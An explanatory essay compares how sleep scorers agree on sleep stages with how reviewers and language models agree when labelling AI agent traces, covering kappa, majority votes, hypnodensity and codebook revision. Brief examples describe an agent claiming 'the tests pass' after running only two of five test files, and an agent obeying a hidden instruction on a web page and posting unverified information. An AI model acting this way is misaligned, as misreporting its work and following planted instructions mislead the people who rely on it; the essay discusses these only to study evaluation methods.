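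### What American and Chinese scorers disagreed about

Deng and colleagues went further than most by looking at the recordings behind the disagreements. They used 40 nights recorded in Beijing, totalling 37,642 epochs. Five Chinese scorers labelled the epochs independently, and the researchers took the majority label. Two American scorers worked together and agreed on a single set of labels. All seven scorers followed the 2014 edition of the AASM manual, but they held no joint session beforehand on how to interpret it.

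The two countries' labels matched in 82% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.75. Among the five Chinese scorers, Deng and colleagues report 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.86. These figures can't both be right if the 86% is raw agreement between pairs, because kappa would then be about 0.81. Either way, agreement was higher within the Chinese laboratory than between the two countries.

Each side consistently favoured certain stages. When the two sides split between N2 and N3, the Chinese scorers chose N3 in 1,811 epochs and N2 in 612. In splits between N1 and N2, they chose N1 in 1,438 epochs and N2 in 393. In splits between W and N1, they chose N1 in 820 epochs and W in 165. Random slips would have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction.

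The researchers then examined 3,156 disputed epochs from 20 of the nights and assigned each a cause.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share of disputed epochs |
|---|---|
| Obvious misreading by a scorer | 33.3% |
| A feature close to a threshold for height, frequency or duration | 29.2% |
| A label carried over from a disputed neighbouring epoch | 18.1% |
| A waveform hard to make out against the background | 8.8% |
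| Confusion between arousal and waking | 7.6% |
| Different readings from different electrodes | 2.2% |
| A feature close to the middle of the epoch, where the N2 rules change | 0.9% |

The share of obvious misreadings depends on the researchers' own judgement of what was obvious. How much disagreement in general comes from error, and how much from ambiguous epochs, is a separate question. The causes connected with the scoring rules are easier to trace. Almost a fifth of the disputes merely carried over a disagreement about a neighbouring epoch.

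Surprisingly, the most disputed boundary was between N2 and N3, even though N3 has the most numerical criterion of any stage. Of the 1,177 disputes examined at that boundary, 845 arose because a wave or a total was close to one of the numerical limits. A precise threshold only helps if scorers can measure precisely, and a person reading a noisy signal at normal speed mostly estimates. Reviewers of AI logs could have the same problem with a rule such as "flag the trace if at least 20% of the steps are wasted".

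Deng and colleagues had one American and one Chinese technologist use a measuring tool to re-examine 951 epochs in which a feature had been close to a threshold or to the middle of the epoch. The technologists marked the edges and peaks of the relevant waves, and the researchers calculated the measurements and derived the stage from them. The technologists' agreement on these epochs rose to 75%. Some of the improvement may come from taking a second look, because nobody rescored the same epochs without the tool.

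### The gain from the 2007 rules

*The visual scoring of sleep in adults*, the review behind the AASM's 2007 rules, found that reliability under the 1968 rules was low for stage 1 (now N1) and moderate for deep sleep. To test whether the new rules improved agreement, Danker-Hopfe, Anderer and colleagues (2009), in *Interrater reliability for sleep scoring*, had scorers label the same 72 recordings under both sets of rules. Of these, 56 came from healthy people and 16 from people with sleep disorders. Kappa was 0.68 under the old rules and 0.76 under the new ones.

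Agreement improved for every stage except N2. Danker-Hopfe, Anderer and colleagues attribute the improvement to using electrodes at the front, centre and back of the head together, and the N2 result to the new rule that an arousal ends the stage.

The size of the gain is less certain than the two kappas suggest, because raw agreement rose only from 80.6% to 82.0%. By the formula for kappa, the old figures imply that scorers would have agreed by chance on about 39% of epochs, and the new figures imply about 25%. That is a large drop for the same nights, especially since merging stages 3 and 4 left fewer labels to choose from, which should, if anything, have raised chance agreement. Scorers may have found less N2 under the new rules, which would lower chance agreement, but hardly by 14 points. The new rules probably helped, though by an amount closer to the small rise in raw agreement than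 to the jump in kappa.

Later editions of the manual don't seem to have improved agreement much. The American and Chinese scorers reached 0.75 with the 2014 edition, and the Sleep Revolution scorers reached 0.71 with the 2020 edition. But the two groups had different scorers and scored different nights, so these figures can't show that agreement stayed the same or fell.

### Why kappas from different studies can't be ranked

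Kappa can vary a lot depending only on which patients are scored. *Interrater reliability between scorers from eight European sleep laboratories* (Danker-Hopfe, Kunz and colleagues, 2004) reported an overall kappa of 0.68 under the old rules, with 0.61 for people with Parkinson's disease and 0.82 for people with generalised anxiety disorder. A study that recruited mostly anxious patients would appear to have better scorers than one that recruited mostly people with Parkinson's.

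Studies also differ in what they compare. In the Sleep Revolution data, the average scorer matched the majority in 86% of epochs but matched another individual scorer in only 79%. The 82.6% from the AASM test measures agreement with a majority, so the comparable figure is the 86%. The match is inexact because each of the ten Sleep Revolution scorers helped decide the majority, which raises agreement slightly, while the AASM test had thousands of scorers, so one vote made no difference. The 82% for the American and Chinese scorers compares one group's majority with another group's joint decision, and group decisions tend to vary less than individual ones.

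Agreement can also depend on which epochs are counted. The Sleep Revolution recordings contained between a few minutes and several hours of waking before and after sleep. Scorers rarely mislabel the time a person lies awake before first falling asleep, so Nikkonen and colleagues cut each recording to the period between the first and last epochs that any scorer had labelled as sleep. They think this explains why their agreement on W was lower than in some earlier studies.

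If the recordings had included one more hour of waking per night, and all ten scorers had labelled it W, raw agreement would have risen from 79% to 81% and kappa from 0.71 to about 0.75, even with the rest of the night scored as before. That increase in kappa is as large as the gap between the Sleep Revolution study and the American–Chinese one. Agent traces can contain hundreds of routine steps that no reviewer would flag, and a team that counts them all will likewise report a higher kappa than one that counts only the doubtful steps.

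## Ambiguous epochs and mistaken scores

When two scorers give an epoch different stages, one of them may have slipped, such as by overlooking a spindle. They may have different habits, with one regularly scoring close cases as N3 and the other as N2. Or the epoch may fit two stages about equally well, in which case neither has made a mistake. Sleep researchers call such an epoch equivocal. A second look can catch slips and joint training can bring habits closer together, but neither makes an equivocal epoch clearer.

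A single pair of labels looks the same whether the epoch was ambiguous or a scorer made a mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the same people to score the same epochs more than once.

### Two technologists and six scorings

Younes, Raneri and Hanly (2016) had two experienced technologists score 56 nights independently. Months later, each edited their own scores. Each then edited the same set of labels from a scoring program, making six scorings per night. All six matched in 66% of epochs, according to the summary in Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*.

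Younes, Raneri and Hanly sorted the other epochs by the pattern of their labels. They counted an epoch as an error if one technologist's first label differed from the other five labels, and as bias if each technologist gave the same label all three times but the two technologists' labels differed. They classed an epoch as equivocal if the technologists were inconsistent with themselves as well as with each other. Errors made up less than 2% of all epochs, bias 3.5% and equivocal epochs 28%. The equivocal share ranged from 3% of the night in one patient to 76% in another.

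These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues, who attributed a third of the disagreements between American and Chinese scorers to obvious misreading. Part of the gap arises because Deng's team looked at the recordings and decided what a scorer should have seen, whereas Younes's team relied on whether the technologists changed their minds. If a technologist misread a faint alpha rhythm the same way three times, Deng's team would count it as a mistake and Younes's team would count it as bias.

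Younes's method probably also undercounts bias, because it requires perfect consistency. Suppose one technologist chooses N3 in 80% of close cases and the other chooses N2 in 80% of them. If they decide independently each time, each will choose their preferred stage all three times in only about half of these epochs (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and both will do so in about a quarter. The method would class nearly all the rest as equivocal or unanimous, even though the two technologists lean in opposite directions. Starting from a program's labels adds to the undercount, since a technologist who lets a doubtful label stand will look undecided.

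Consistent differences between scorers seem to be common. In *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep*, Anderer, Ross and colleagues (2023) compared twelve technologists who had each scored the same ten nights. They tested all 66 pairs of technologists for differences in total sleep time and in the minutes spent in each of the four sleep stages. Of these 330 comparisons, 104 were significant at the 1% level, when chance alone would produce about three. Only five pairs showed no significant difference on any measure.

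These results are consistent with many epochs being ambiguous. A scorer's preference for N3 doesn't affect the label of a clear stretch of R, but it can decide the label when an epoch's slow waves add up to about six seconds. Much of the bias therefore appears in epochs that are hard to classify.

### Whether most epochs are ambiguous

Bakker and colleagues make a bolder claim, that ambiguity is "the rule rather than the exception". They took three existing sets of recordings and counted the epochs on which every scorer agreed. The share was 46% with six scorers, 38% with nine and 32% with twelve. They also worked out the average for every possible smaller group of scorers, and found that unanimity falls along a smooth curve, where *n* is the number of scorers:

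unanimous epochs (%) ≈ 98 × *n*^−0.44

This gives 72% for two scorers, 33% for twelve and just under 25% for 24. Bakker and colleagues conclude that 70% to 80% of epochs are ambiguous to some degree, and that a hypnogram with one stage per epoch is misleading. Six of the nine authors worked for Philips, and the paper tests a Philips scoring program that gives a probability for each stage.

We can check the claim by assuming that no epoch is harder than any other, and that each scorer independently has the same chance *p* of choosing the correct stage in every epoch. If we ignore shared mistakes, two scorers agree only when both are correct, so *p*² is about 0.72. The probability that all twelve are correct is then *p*¹² = 0.72⁶, or about 14%. Allowing for shared mistakes would lower both *p* and this prediction.

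The observed figure of 32% is more than twice as high. This is good evidence that disagreement clusters in certain epochs that are much harder to score, while others are clear enough for almost everyone to get right. It doesn't show that most epochs are ambiguous.

A single dissenter makes an epoch count as ambiguous, even if that scorer simply made a mistake. If each of twelve scorers made random mistakes in 1% of epochs, 11% of clear epochs would have at least one wrong label. The share of unanimous epochs also keeps falling as more people score them. Extending the curve to 1,000 scorers leaves only about 5% of epochs unanimous, so nearly all sleep would count as ambiguous simply because so many people had scored it.

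Another of Bakker and colleagues' results gives a rough idea of how many epochs have only a lone dissenter. They compared each of the twelve scorers with the other eleven, and counted a match if at least one of the eleven had chosen the same stage. The average kappa was 0.96, which implies that a scorer chose a stage nobody else did in about 3% of epochs. If these epochs were different for each scorer, about 35% of all epochs would contain a lone vote, or about half of the 68% that weren't unanimous. In the rest of the non-unanimous epochs, about a third of the total, each stage chosen would have had at least two votes. At least a third of all epochs therefore have a split between stages with two or more votes each. The share could be as high as two-thirds, because an epoch with a lone vote can also have such a split between two other stages.

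The manual may leave open many of the epochs that would divide scorers from different laboratories, and a laboratory can settle these by convention. Bakker's curve predicts that three scorers will be unanimous in about 60% of epochs. In the Korean study by Choi and colleagues, the kappa of 0.932 among three scorers implies about 92%, assuming an ordinary mix of stages. Some of the difference may be because they scored different nights from Bakker's, including some from people who slept normally, but they had also agreed beforehand on how to read the manual.

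Settling ambiguous epochs doesn't make the labels right. In the set with twelve scorers, the two who agreed best with each other had a kappa of 0.78, but one of them had a kappa of only 0.64 against the group's consensus, the second lowest of the twelve. Bakker and colleagues suggest that such pairs may share a bias, possibly from aligning their interpretations.

### Hypnodensity

If some epochs fit more than one stage, a chart of the night could show it. Anderer and colleagues describe an epoch from a 76-year-old man with sleep apnoea. As he was falling asleep, his breathing became shallow and he had an arousal. Seven of the twelve scorers labelled the epoch N2, four labelled it N1 and one labelled it W. A hypnogram based on the majority would show N2, while a hypnodensity would show a probability of 0.58 for N2, 0.33 for N1 and 0.08 for W.

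These probabilities, plotted across the night, form coloured bands stacked to a constant height. A single colour from top to bottom means everyone agreed. The man's chart would be a single colour for only six of the 50 epochs around the time he fell asleep. Over the whole night, all twelve scorers agreed on 37% of epochs, but never on an epoch that any of them labelled N1 or N3.

A hypnodensity shows how the scorers divided, but not why. In the example, the vote for W could be a mistake. The four votes for N1 could come from scorers who took the arousal as the end of N2, and the seven for N2 from scorers who didn't. Or the signals might be so evenly balanced between N1 and N2 that any of the scorers could have chosen either stage.

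Bakker and colleagues describe a longer stretch from one patient in which habit seems the better explanation. Six scorers marked it as a mostly solid block of N3, four marked it as a mostly solid block of N2, and two used a mixture. The hypnodensity is about 0.6 for N3 and 0.4 for N2, which could also result if every scorer had been unsure. Only the separate hypnograms show that most scorers chose one stage consistently but disagreed over which, so it is worth recording who gave each label as well as the totals.

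Few clinics could have twelve people score every night, so in practice the probabilities would have to come from a program trained on many scorers' labels.

### What a majority vote removes

For the man with sleep apnoea, the results a doctor would read depended heavily on the scorer. One scorer found 23.5 minutes of N1 and another found 134. Three found no N3, while a fourth found more than an hour.

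| | Lowest to highest scorer (minutes) | Mean of the 12 scorers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 23.5 to 134 | 78.3 | 62 |
| N2 | 180 to 311.5 | 240.1 | 259 |
| N3 | 0 to 67 | 26.6 | 20.5 |
| R | 22 to 42 | 29.7 | 31 |
| Total sleep | 348 to 408 | 374.7 | 372.5 |

A majority vote removes the extremes but shifts the totals, giving 16 minutes less N1 and 19 minutes more N2 than the average scorer found. This happens because N1 often comes second in the vote. Suppose ten epochs each have seven votes for N2, four for N1 and one for W. The majority label is N2 every time, so the hypnogram shows five minutes of N2 and no N1, but the average scorer found one minute and 40 seconds of N1 in those epochs. Adding up the N1 probabilities in the hypnodensity gives the same figure as averaging the scorers' totals.

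The mean isn't necessarily the true amount of N1 either. If most scorers tend to score too much N1, the mean will be too high. But unlike a majority vote, the mean doesn't shrink a stage merely because scorers find it hard to agree on.

Ties are a smaller problem. Nikkonen and colleagues found that 3.6% of epochs in the Sleep Revolution study ended in a tie between stages. Bakker and colleagues broke ties by giving more weight to scorers who usually agreed with the group. This is reasonable if the other scorers are careless, but it pulls the consensus further towards the most common scoring habits.

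### Accepting more than one stage

Gerardy and colleagues (2023) proposed a different way to judge scorers, which accepts more than one stage for some epochs. They used 70 nights, each scored by six technologists. If only two of the six chose a stage, the usual method would count both as wrong. The researchers calculated that two random errors would coincide less than 5% of the time, so they accepted any stage chosen by at least two technologists. In an epoch with seven votes for N2, four for N1 and one for W, scorers could choose N2 or N1 without penalty, but not W.

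They then tested each technologist against the other five. Average agreement was 80.8% when the technologist had to match the majority, and 96.1% when any acceptable stage would do. The commentary *Are pictures worth a thousand sleep signals?* presents this as a possible answer to the modest agreement between human scorers. The labels hadn't changed, though, and a more lenient test will always produce a higher score. The new rule is useful because it reduces the share of a technologist's labels counted as wrong from about a fifth, many of them defensible, to about 4%, which are much more likely to be slips worth discussing with the technologist. The weakest of the six reached only 89.8% under the new rule, so it can still separate good scorers from poorer ones.

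The calculation accounts for random errors but not for errors that come from shared habits. Two technologists who trained together may both mislabel the same kind of epoch, and their votes would make the mistake acceptable. The threshold also has to rise with the number of scorers. In the AASM's test, thousands of people label each epoch, so two votes would make almost any stage acceptable.

### Keeping the spread of labels for AI traces

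Teams that label agent traces often ask raters to find the step where a failed run went wrong, and most settle on a single answer. *ReCast* (2026) assigned one root-cause step to each of 1,496 failed runs. Three language models each picked a step for every run. They were unanimous on 766 runs and split two to one on 346, and the researchers reviewed the other 384 by hand.

Other teams remove or redefine the doubtful cases. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 110 failed coding runs, then kept the 86 in which at least two chose the same step. The agreement they report for coding covers only those 86, which is like leaving out the hardest epochs before measuring how well sleep scorers agree. In a separate exercise on smaller errors, they counted a step as an error only if all three annotators marked it, so every disputed step became a non-error. *HINTBench*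 (2026) uses a fixed order of checks to choose between explanations that fit the same step, much as sleep scorers check for N3 before N2. This can make raters more consistent, but the final label doesn't show that a second explanation also fitted.

Asking annotators for this information is a simple way to keep some of it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators marked each label as confident or uncertain before they discussed the runs and agreed on one answer. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) lets annotators mark a set of steps that contributed to a failure instead of choosing one.

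Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, go further and recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In their model, labels vary because raters interpret the task differently, lose attention, or have to pick one answer when several seem right. They tested five commercial language models as raters of toxicity in text. The model that looked best under the usual comparison with single human labels performed 34% worse than the one their method chose. Opinions probably differ more about toxicity than about whether an agent ran its tests, so forcing a single label may do less harm with traces. Still, their approach has a practical advantage over Gerardy's, because even one rater can report that two labels fit.

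A team with several labels per trace has to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent runs two of a project's five test files and reports that "the tests pass". Six of ten reviewers call the report accurate and four call it unsupported. Across 100 traces like this, a majority vote gives a total of zero unsupported reports, while the average reviewer labels 40 as unsupported. As with N1, a label that usually comes second mostly disappears from the total under a majority vote.

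But averaging does badly when the disagreement comes from slips. Suppose 1,000 traces contain five unmistakable false reports, and every reviewer catches all five but also flags 1% of the other traces by mistake. The reviewers' average count will be about 15, while a majority vote will almost certainly give the correct five. The team therefore needs to know which kind of disagreement it has. One way to find out is to have reviewers relabel some traces after a few weeks, as Younes's technologists did.

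The spread of labels can also help train automated raters. In *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases*, Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023) give the example of an epoch that five scorers labelled W, W, W, N1 and N2. Training on the majority label would train a program to give W 100%. They instead used a target halfway between that and the scorers' votes, which gives 80% for W and 10% each for N1 and N2. Programs trained this way produced hypnodensities up to 6.4% closer to those of the scorers.

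Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people have good reasons to disagree, models should learn the spread of their labels. They trained small classifiers on three datasets, covering logical relations between sentences, politeness and hard-to-recognise photographs. Compared with training on majority labels, accuracy was about the same for politeness and photographs, and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for logical relations. The predictions also matched the annotators' spread more closely. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but its figures for the separate datasets work out at 32%, 16% and 13%, or about 20% on average. Some improvement was expected because the classifiers were trained to match the spread. The accuracy results are more useful, since they suggest that keeping the disagreement does little harm to accuracy.

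Language models can supply extra labels, but their disagreements may not be a substitute for human ones. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two models gave conflicting safety labels to between 10% and 20% of samples, but *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that models are generally poor at predicting where people will disagree. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a large panel of them can amount to only a few independent votes (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

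Researchers can check an agent trace by restarting the agent from the middle of the run, but they can't replay a night of sleep from 2 a.m. to see whether it turns out differently. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed runs on coding tasks, restarted the agent many times from different steps, and measured how often it went on to succeed. They calculated each step's share of the blame by dividing the drop in the success rate at that step by the success rate at the start of the task. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it, so that step removed most or all of the agent's remaining chance of success.

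In most of the failed runs (30 of 47), no single step accounted for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues write that asking for the first mistake in such a run "forces a point onto a slope". Reviewers who choose different steps may all be partly right, and more measurement doesn't necessarily produce a single answer. The researchers used an average of 331 restarts per run, but when they simulated repeating the procedure, it identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

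## How far reviewers agree on what an AI agent did

People who review the same agent run usually agree on whether it succeeded. They agree less often on which step caused a failure, and even less often on what kind of mistake the agent made. Several of the highest published agreement figures come from raters who had revised the codebook together or corrected the same draft labels, so newcomers would probably agree less often.

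### What counts as one item

Reviewers of agent traces have no fixed epoch, so they have to choose their own unit, and the format of the log often limits the choice. Some formats store a run as a flat list of messages, while others place each tool call inside the agent that made it. In one set of 40 runs that Huang and colleagues loaded into Annotrace, a helper agent's work arrived as a single block of text in which reasoning, searches and search results alternated. Annotrace splits such a block into cycles of one thought, one action and one response. When a step contains smaller steps, the tool lets reviewers label only the smaller ones, so they don't label the same behaviour twice.

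Even a reviewer who labelled every message in the trivia run described earlier might miss that the helper's reasoning contradicted its reply. The helper replied that the man was an actor, which was true, so the reviewer would probably accept it. Only a reviewer labelling cycles would have a separate place to record the contradiction.

Other questions need other units of labelling. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and agents work on the same machine-learning competitions. The only record of the people's work is the versions of their code that they chose to save, so the researchers label the change from each saved version to the next. They cannot see anything a person tried and deleted between saves.

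If raters mark a stretch of steps instead of a fixed unit, they can disagree about where a problem starts and ends before they name it. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two language models mark failures in 1,821 recorded runs of six tasks, including text adventures and online shopping. They counted two marked stretches as the same failure if at least half of all the steps the two covered between them were in both. Even under this lenient rule, agreement on location ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across the tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

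Larger units also leave fewer labels to compare. Two models that labelled six runs in Annotrace agreed on 20 of 22 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.82. One more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.73.

### Success, harm and kinds of mistake

Success is among the easier things to label in an agent's run. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse, keyboard and typed commands. Ten graduate students in AI checked the runs against lists of requirements, and a run counted as a success only if it met every requirement. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs. Agreement on success, measured by kappa, was 0.77, 0.86 and 0.88.

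Raw agreement ranged from 89% to 99%. It was highest for an agent that rarely succeeded, which left the students few successes to disagree on. Agreement on positive cases, the measure Vanbelle and colleagues recommend, was almost the same for all three agents, at 0.85 to 0.89.

The students also marked the step that caused each failure, the first visible sign of it and the type of error. The agreement figures cover only whether the agent succeeded, so they don't measure how reliable these harder labels are.

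*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs generated by an automated pipeline, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe run is labelled for where the risk came from (8 options), how the agent failed (14) and what harm followed (10). Three graduate students independently labelled 50 unsafe runs, and the researchers compared their answers with the benchmark's labels, which five reviewers had already audited. The students matched 82% to 86% of the labels for the source of the risk and 80% to 88% of those for harm, but only 60% to 72% of those for how the agent failed.

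One of the paper's examples shows why failure modes are harder to label. An agent reads a page with a hidden instruction, skips a verification step and posts an unverified summary to a chat server. The harm is fairly clear, because the agent has spread unreliable information. But the failure could be improper tool use (which includes trusting a tool's output without checking it), departing from the required procedure, or providing unverified information. All three are on the list of failure modes, and annotators must choose the one most central to the chain of events.

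In *BenchTrace*, the two models' kappa for failure mode ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks. These figures are low even though the comparison favoured agreement. Both models started from the same draft, produced by a program with fixed rules. The researchers also counted only failures that both models located in roughly the same steps and called a main cause of the poor result, so a failure that only one model found didn't lower kappa.

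The BenchTrace paper attributes the two lowest kappas to more complex sets of failure modes. The number of modes can't be the whole explanation, because the science task had the most modes (15) and the second-highest kappa (0.53), while the text adventures had fewer than half as many modes and a kappa of only 0.30. Overlapping definitions may matter more. In the text adventures, a "loop" means repeating the same action in the same room without progress, and "feedback blindness" means repeating an action after the game has rejected it. An agent that tries the same locked door five times meets both definitions.

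Raters can also be consistent individually but disagree with each other. Yan and colleagues measured how consistently a language model labelled the same program changes when it repeated the task, and how well two models agreed. The table gives the kappas.

| Label | Same model, repeated | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the work, such as preparing data | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Purpose of the change | 0.83 | 0.61 |
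| Size of the change | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Part of the gap comes from answers that a program couldn't read, which counted as disagreements between the two models. Without them, kappa for purpose rises to 0.72. Still, the model was most consistent with itself on size, the label on which the two models agreed least. That could happen if each model applied its own consistent cutoff between "micro" and "minor" edits. The two Sleep Revolution scorers who were furthest apart on N3 probably differed in a similar way.

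### Where a failure begins

Finding the step where a run went wrong takes more judgement than deciding that it failed. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives annotators a procedure for coding agents. The annotator starts from the failed test, finds the step that produced the error, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The annotator keeps working backwards until the earlier steps contain no error or are unrelated to the failure. The earliest decision in the chain is the "error-critical" step.

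Annotators also follow rules for doubtful cases, much as sleep scorers do. They count a partly correct step as incorrect and add a note. If a download fails because of the network, they blame the agent only if it could have taken another approach. They can consult the reference solution and enter the agent's working environment to check what happened.

Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the runs and reached a kappa of 0.73 for the error-critical step. Runs averaged between 20 and 44 steps, depending on the software around the model, so two people would rarely pick the same step by chance. If each step counted as a possible answer, a kappa of 0.73 means they chose the same step in about three out of four runs.

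Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, argue that a failure has no single starting point. They label three steps in 1,184 failed coding runs: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers ("lock-in"), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7. Half the runs had locked in by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign by about step 16.

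In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had committed to building the site in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository. A reviewer could reasonably give any of these three steps as the start of the failure, depending on the question the reviewer was asked.

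The choice of definition affects a large share of runs. In 44% of the failed runs, at least three steps separated the decisive error from lock-in. Hu and colleagues found an even longer delay before errors became visible on the desktop, with a median of 17 steps. Of the errors they annotated, 78% surfaced three or more steps after their cause.

Sleep onset poses a similar problem, and scorers find the last epoch before it especially hard to score. People fall asleep gradually, and their eyes, muscles and brain waves don't always change at the same time. But the AASM's manual defines sleep onset, so scorers who disagree about it are disagreeing over whether the evidence meets a shared criterion. Two reviewers of a failed run may instead be looking for different events.

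Even a shared definition may need a fallback when the record is incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies failures described in research papers and on the software-sharing site GitHub. Its annotators assign a failure to the stage where the fault entered the work, if there is evidence of it, and otherwise to the stage where the failure first became visible. Sleep scorers have a comparable fallback for people who produce no alpha waves. With either fallback, the recorded start depends partly on what the record shows.

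A reviewer can't label an error as decisive until the run is over, because the label depends on how the run ends. Sleep onset is different, since an epoch of N1 remains N1 even if the person wakes a minute later. Agents often recover from errors. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had overcome at least one. The same wrong command could therefore be the decisive error in one run and an error the agent recovers from in another.

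Zhao and colleagues report kappas of at least 0.94 for all three steps, well above the 0.73 in *CodeTracer*, even though about 71% of their runs came from the CodeTracer collection. One reason is that they used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so the score drops only slightly if one annotator chooses step 7 and another chooses step 8. Partial credit makes sense for measuring how early failures begin, but it is less helpful for deciding which step to fix, because step 7 may be a faulty edit and step 8 a harmless search. Their annotators also started from a language model's draft, which could have raised agreement further.

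### Codebooks revised until the raters agree

The sleep studies measure agreement mostly among ordinary scorers applying a manual that others wrote, whereas studies of AI agent traces often measure agreement among the people who developed the labels.

MAST, a list of failure modes for multi-agent systems, came from this kind of process. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined about 150 traces without a fixed list of labels and grouped the problems they found into 14 failure modes under three headings: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Three annotators then labelled a few traces, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and tried again on further traces. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88. Using further traces guards against raters simply remembering the agreed answers,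 but the raters still knew the reasoning behind each definition, including anything the written version left out.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure with agents that carry out a research project from first idea to written report. Three experts labelled 50 runs against a list of failure patterns, then added, merged or clarified patterns and labelled again. After five rounds they had a list of 45 patterns and a kappa of 0.85. The paper describes a single sample of 50 runs. If the experts labelled those same runs in every round, some of their agreement reflects cases they had already discussed.

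Revising a codebook can raise agreement in three ways. Clearer definitions should help anyone who uses them later. Merging two patterns that raters confuse also raises agreement, but it discards a distinction, as merging N1 and N2 does in sleep scoring. Shared memories of particular cases help only the raters who discussed them. The final kappa combines all three effects, and separating them requires new raters working on new traces.

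Fei and colleagues also found that experts agreed more easily on patterns with concrete evidence, such as a program that contradicts the agent's report, than on patterns that required a judgement about the agent's thinking. The researchers treat one group of these harder patterns, "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability", as less certain throughout. A single kappa of 0.85 does not show this difference, just as an overall kappa for sleep staging does not show that scorers agree less on N1.

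*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* comes closest to the test that sleep researchers use. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because raters drew the boundaries between labels differently. The researchers revised the codebook, froze it, and trained a second annotator on separate records. The second annotator then labelled 230 failures without seeing any earlier labels. The table compares these labels with the originals.

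| Label | Kappa, 150 failures from GitHub | Kappa, 80 failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent or something outside it was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Specific type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These figures are lower than those for MAST and the research agents, but they are better evidence of what a trained newcomer could do with the written codebook. A kappa of 0.65 is respectable for a list of 65 types. But the task was easier than reading a raw trace. The researchers had already divided the material into descriptions of single faults, so the second annotator only had to classify each fault, not find it in a run of several hundred steps.

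The same study shows that whether a codebook covers a case can be as uncertain as which label the case should get. The researchers tested how many of their GitHub failures MAST could describe, using a random sample of 50. They first checked whether each failure's assigned type had a counterpart in MAST, and for 33 failures it did not. They then read the failures one by one and judged that 39 had no place in MAST. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures, a kappa of about 0.32.

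Most of the other studies meet only part of the sleep field's standard. In *CodeTracer*, the double-labelled runs were a random sample and the annotators worked independently, but every annotator was also an author of the paper. In *ATBench*, three students worked from the written definitions, but they all had a background in agent safety and labelled only 50 runs. In *CUA-Recovery*, students worked independently on a large sample, but the comparison of their labels covers only success.

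The Korean sleep study may be the closest equivalent to the research-agent study, since its three scorers also aligned their interpretations beforehand. But other laboratories use the same sleep-scoring manual, so researchers can see how much less scorers agree elsewhere, which isn't possible for a codebook that only one team has used.

### Labels that start as drafts

Reading long traces is slow, so many teams have a program or a language model suggest labels first. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs containing more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for each. Two people then independently checked every failed run against the full trace, corrected the draft and settled their remaining differences by discussion. Before that discussion, their agreement on the cause of the decisive error had a kappa of 0.83.

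A good draft can improve labels as well as agreement. If it points to a silent failure at step 2, both reviewers are more likely to notice the failure. But reviewers will also agree if they both accept the same doubtful suggestion, and kappa can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose two reviewers working from scratch would agree on the cause of 65% of failures. If both accept the draft without much thought for the same half of the failures, and judge the other half as before, they will agree on 82.5%, even though their own judgement is no more consistent.

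*ATBench* offers some indirect evidence of this effect. In the audit, reviewers saw the labels the pipeline had assigned and changed any that the run didn't support. The three students chose their own labels. The first column of figures in the table shows the share of labels the audit changed in the 497 unsafe runs, and the second shows how often the students' labels differed from the audited ones.

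| Label | Changed in the audit | Students chose a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 13% | 15% |
| Failure mode | 13% | 33% |
| Harm | 7% | 15% |

For the source of the risk, the students departed from the audited label about as often as the auditors had changed the original. For failure mode, they did so more than twice as often. Auditors may have kept plausible labels that they would not have chosen themselves. The labels were also more likely to be right because the pipeline had built each run to fit them, and many of the students' alternatives may have been worse. Still, the gap is widest for the label whose options overlap most, where a suggestion can most easily sway a reviewer.

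The audit changed only five of the 1,000 verdicts on whether a run was safe. A label that broad rarely leaves reviewers with two plausible answers, so a draft probably influences them less.

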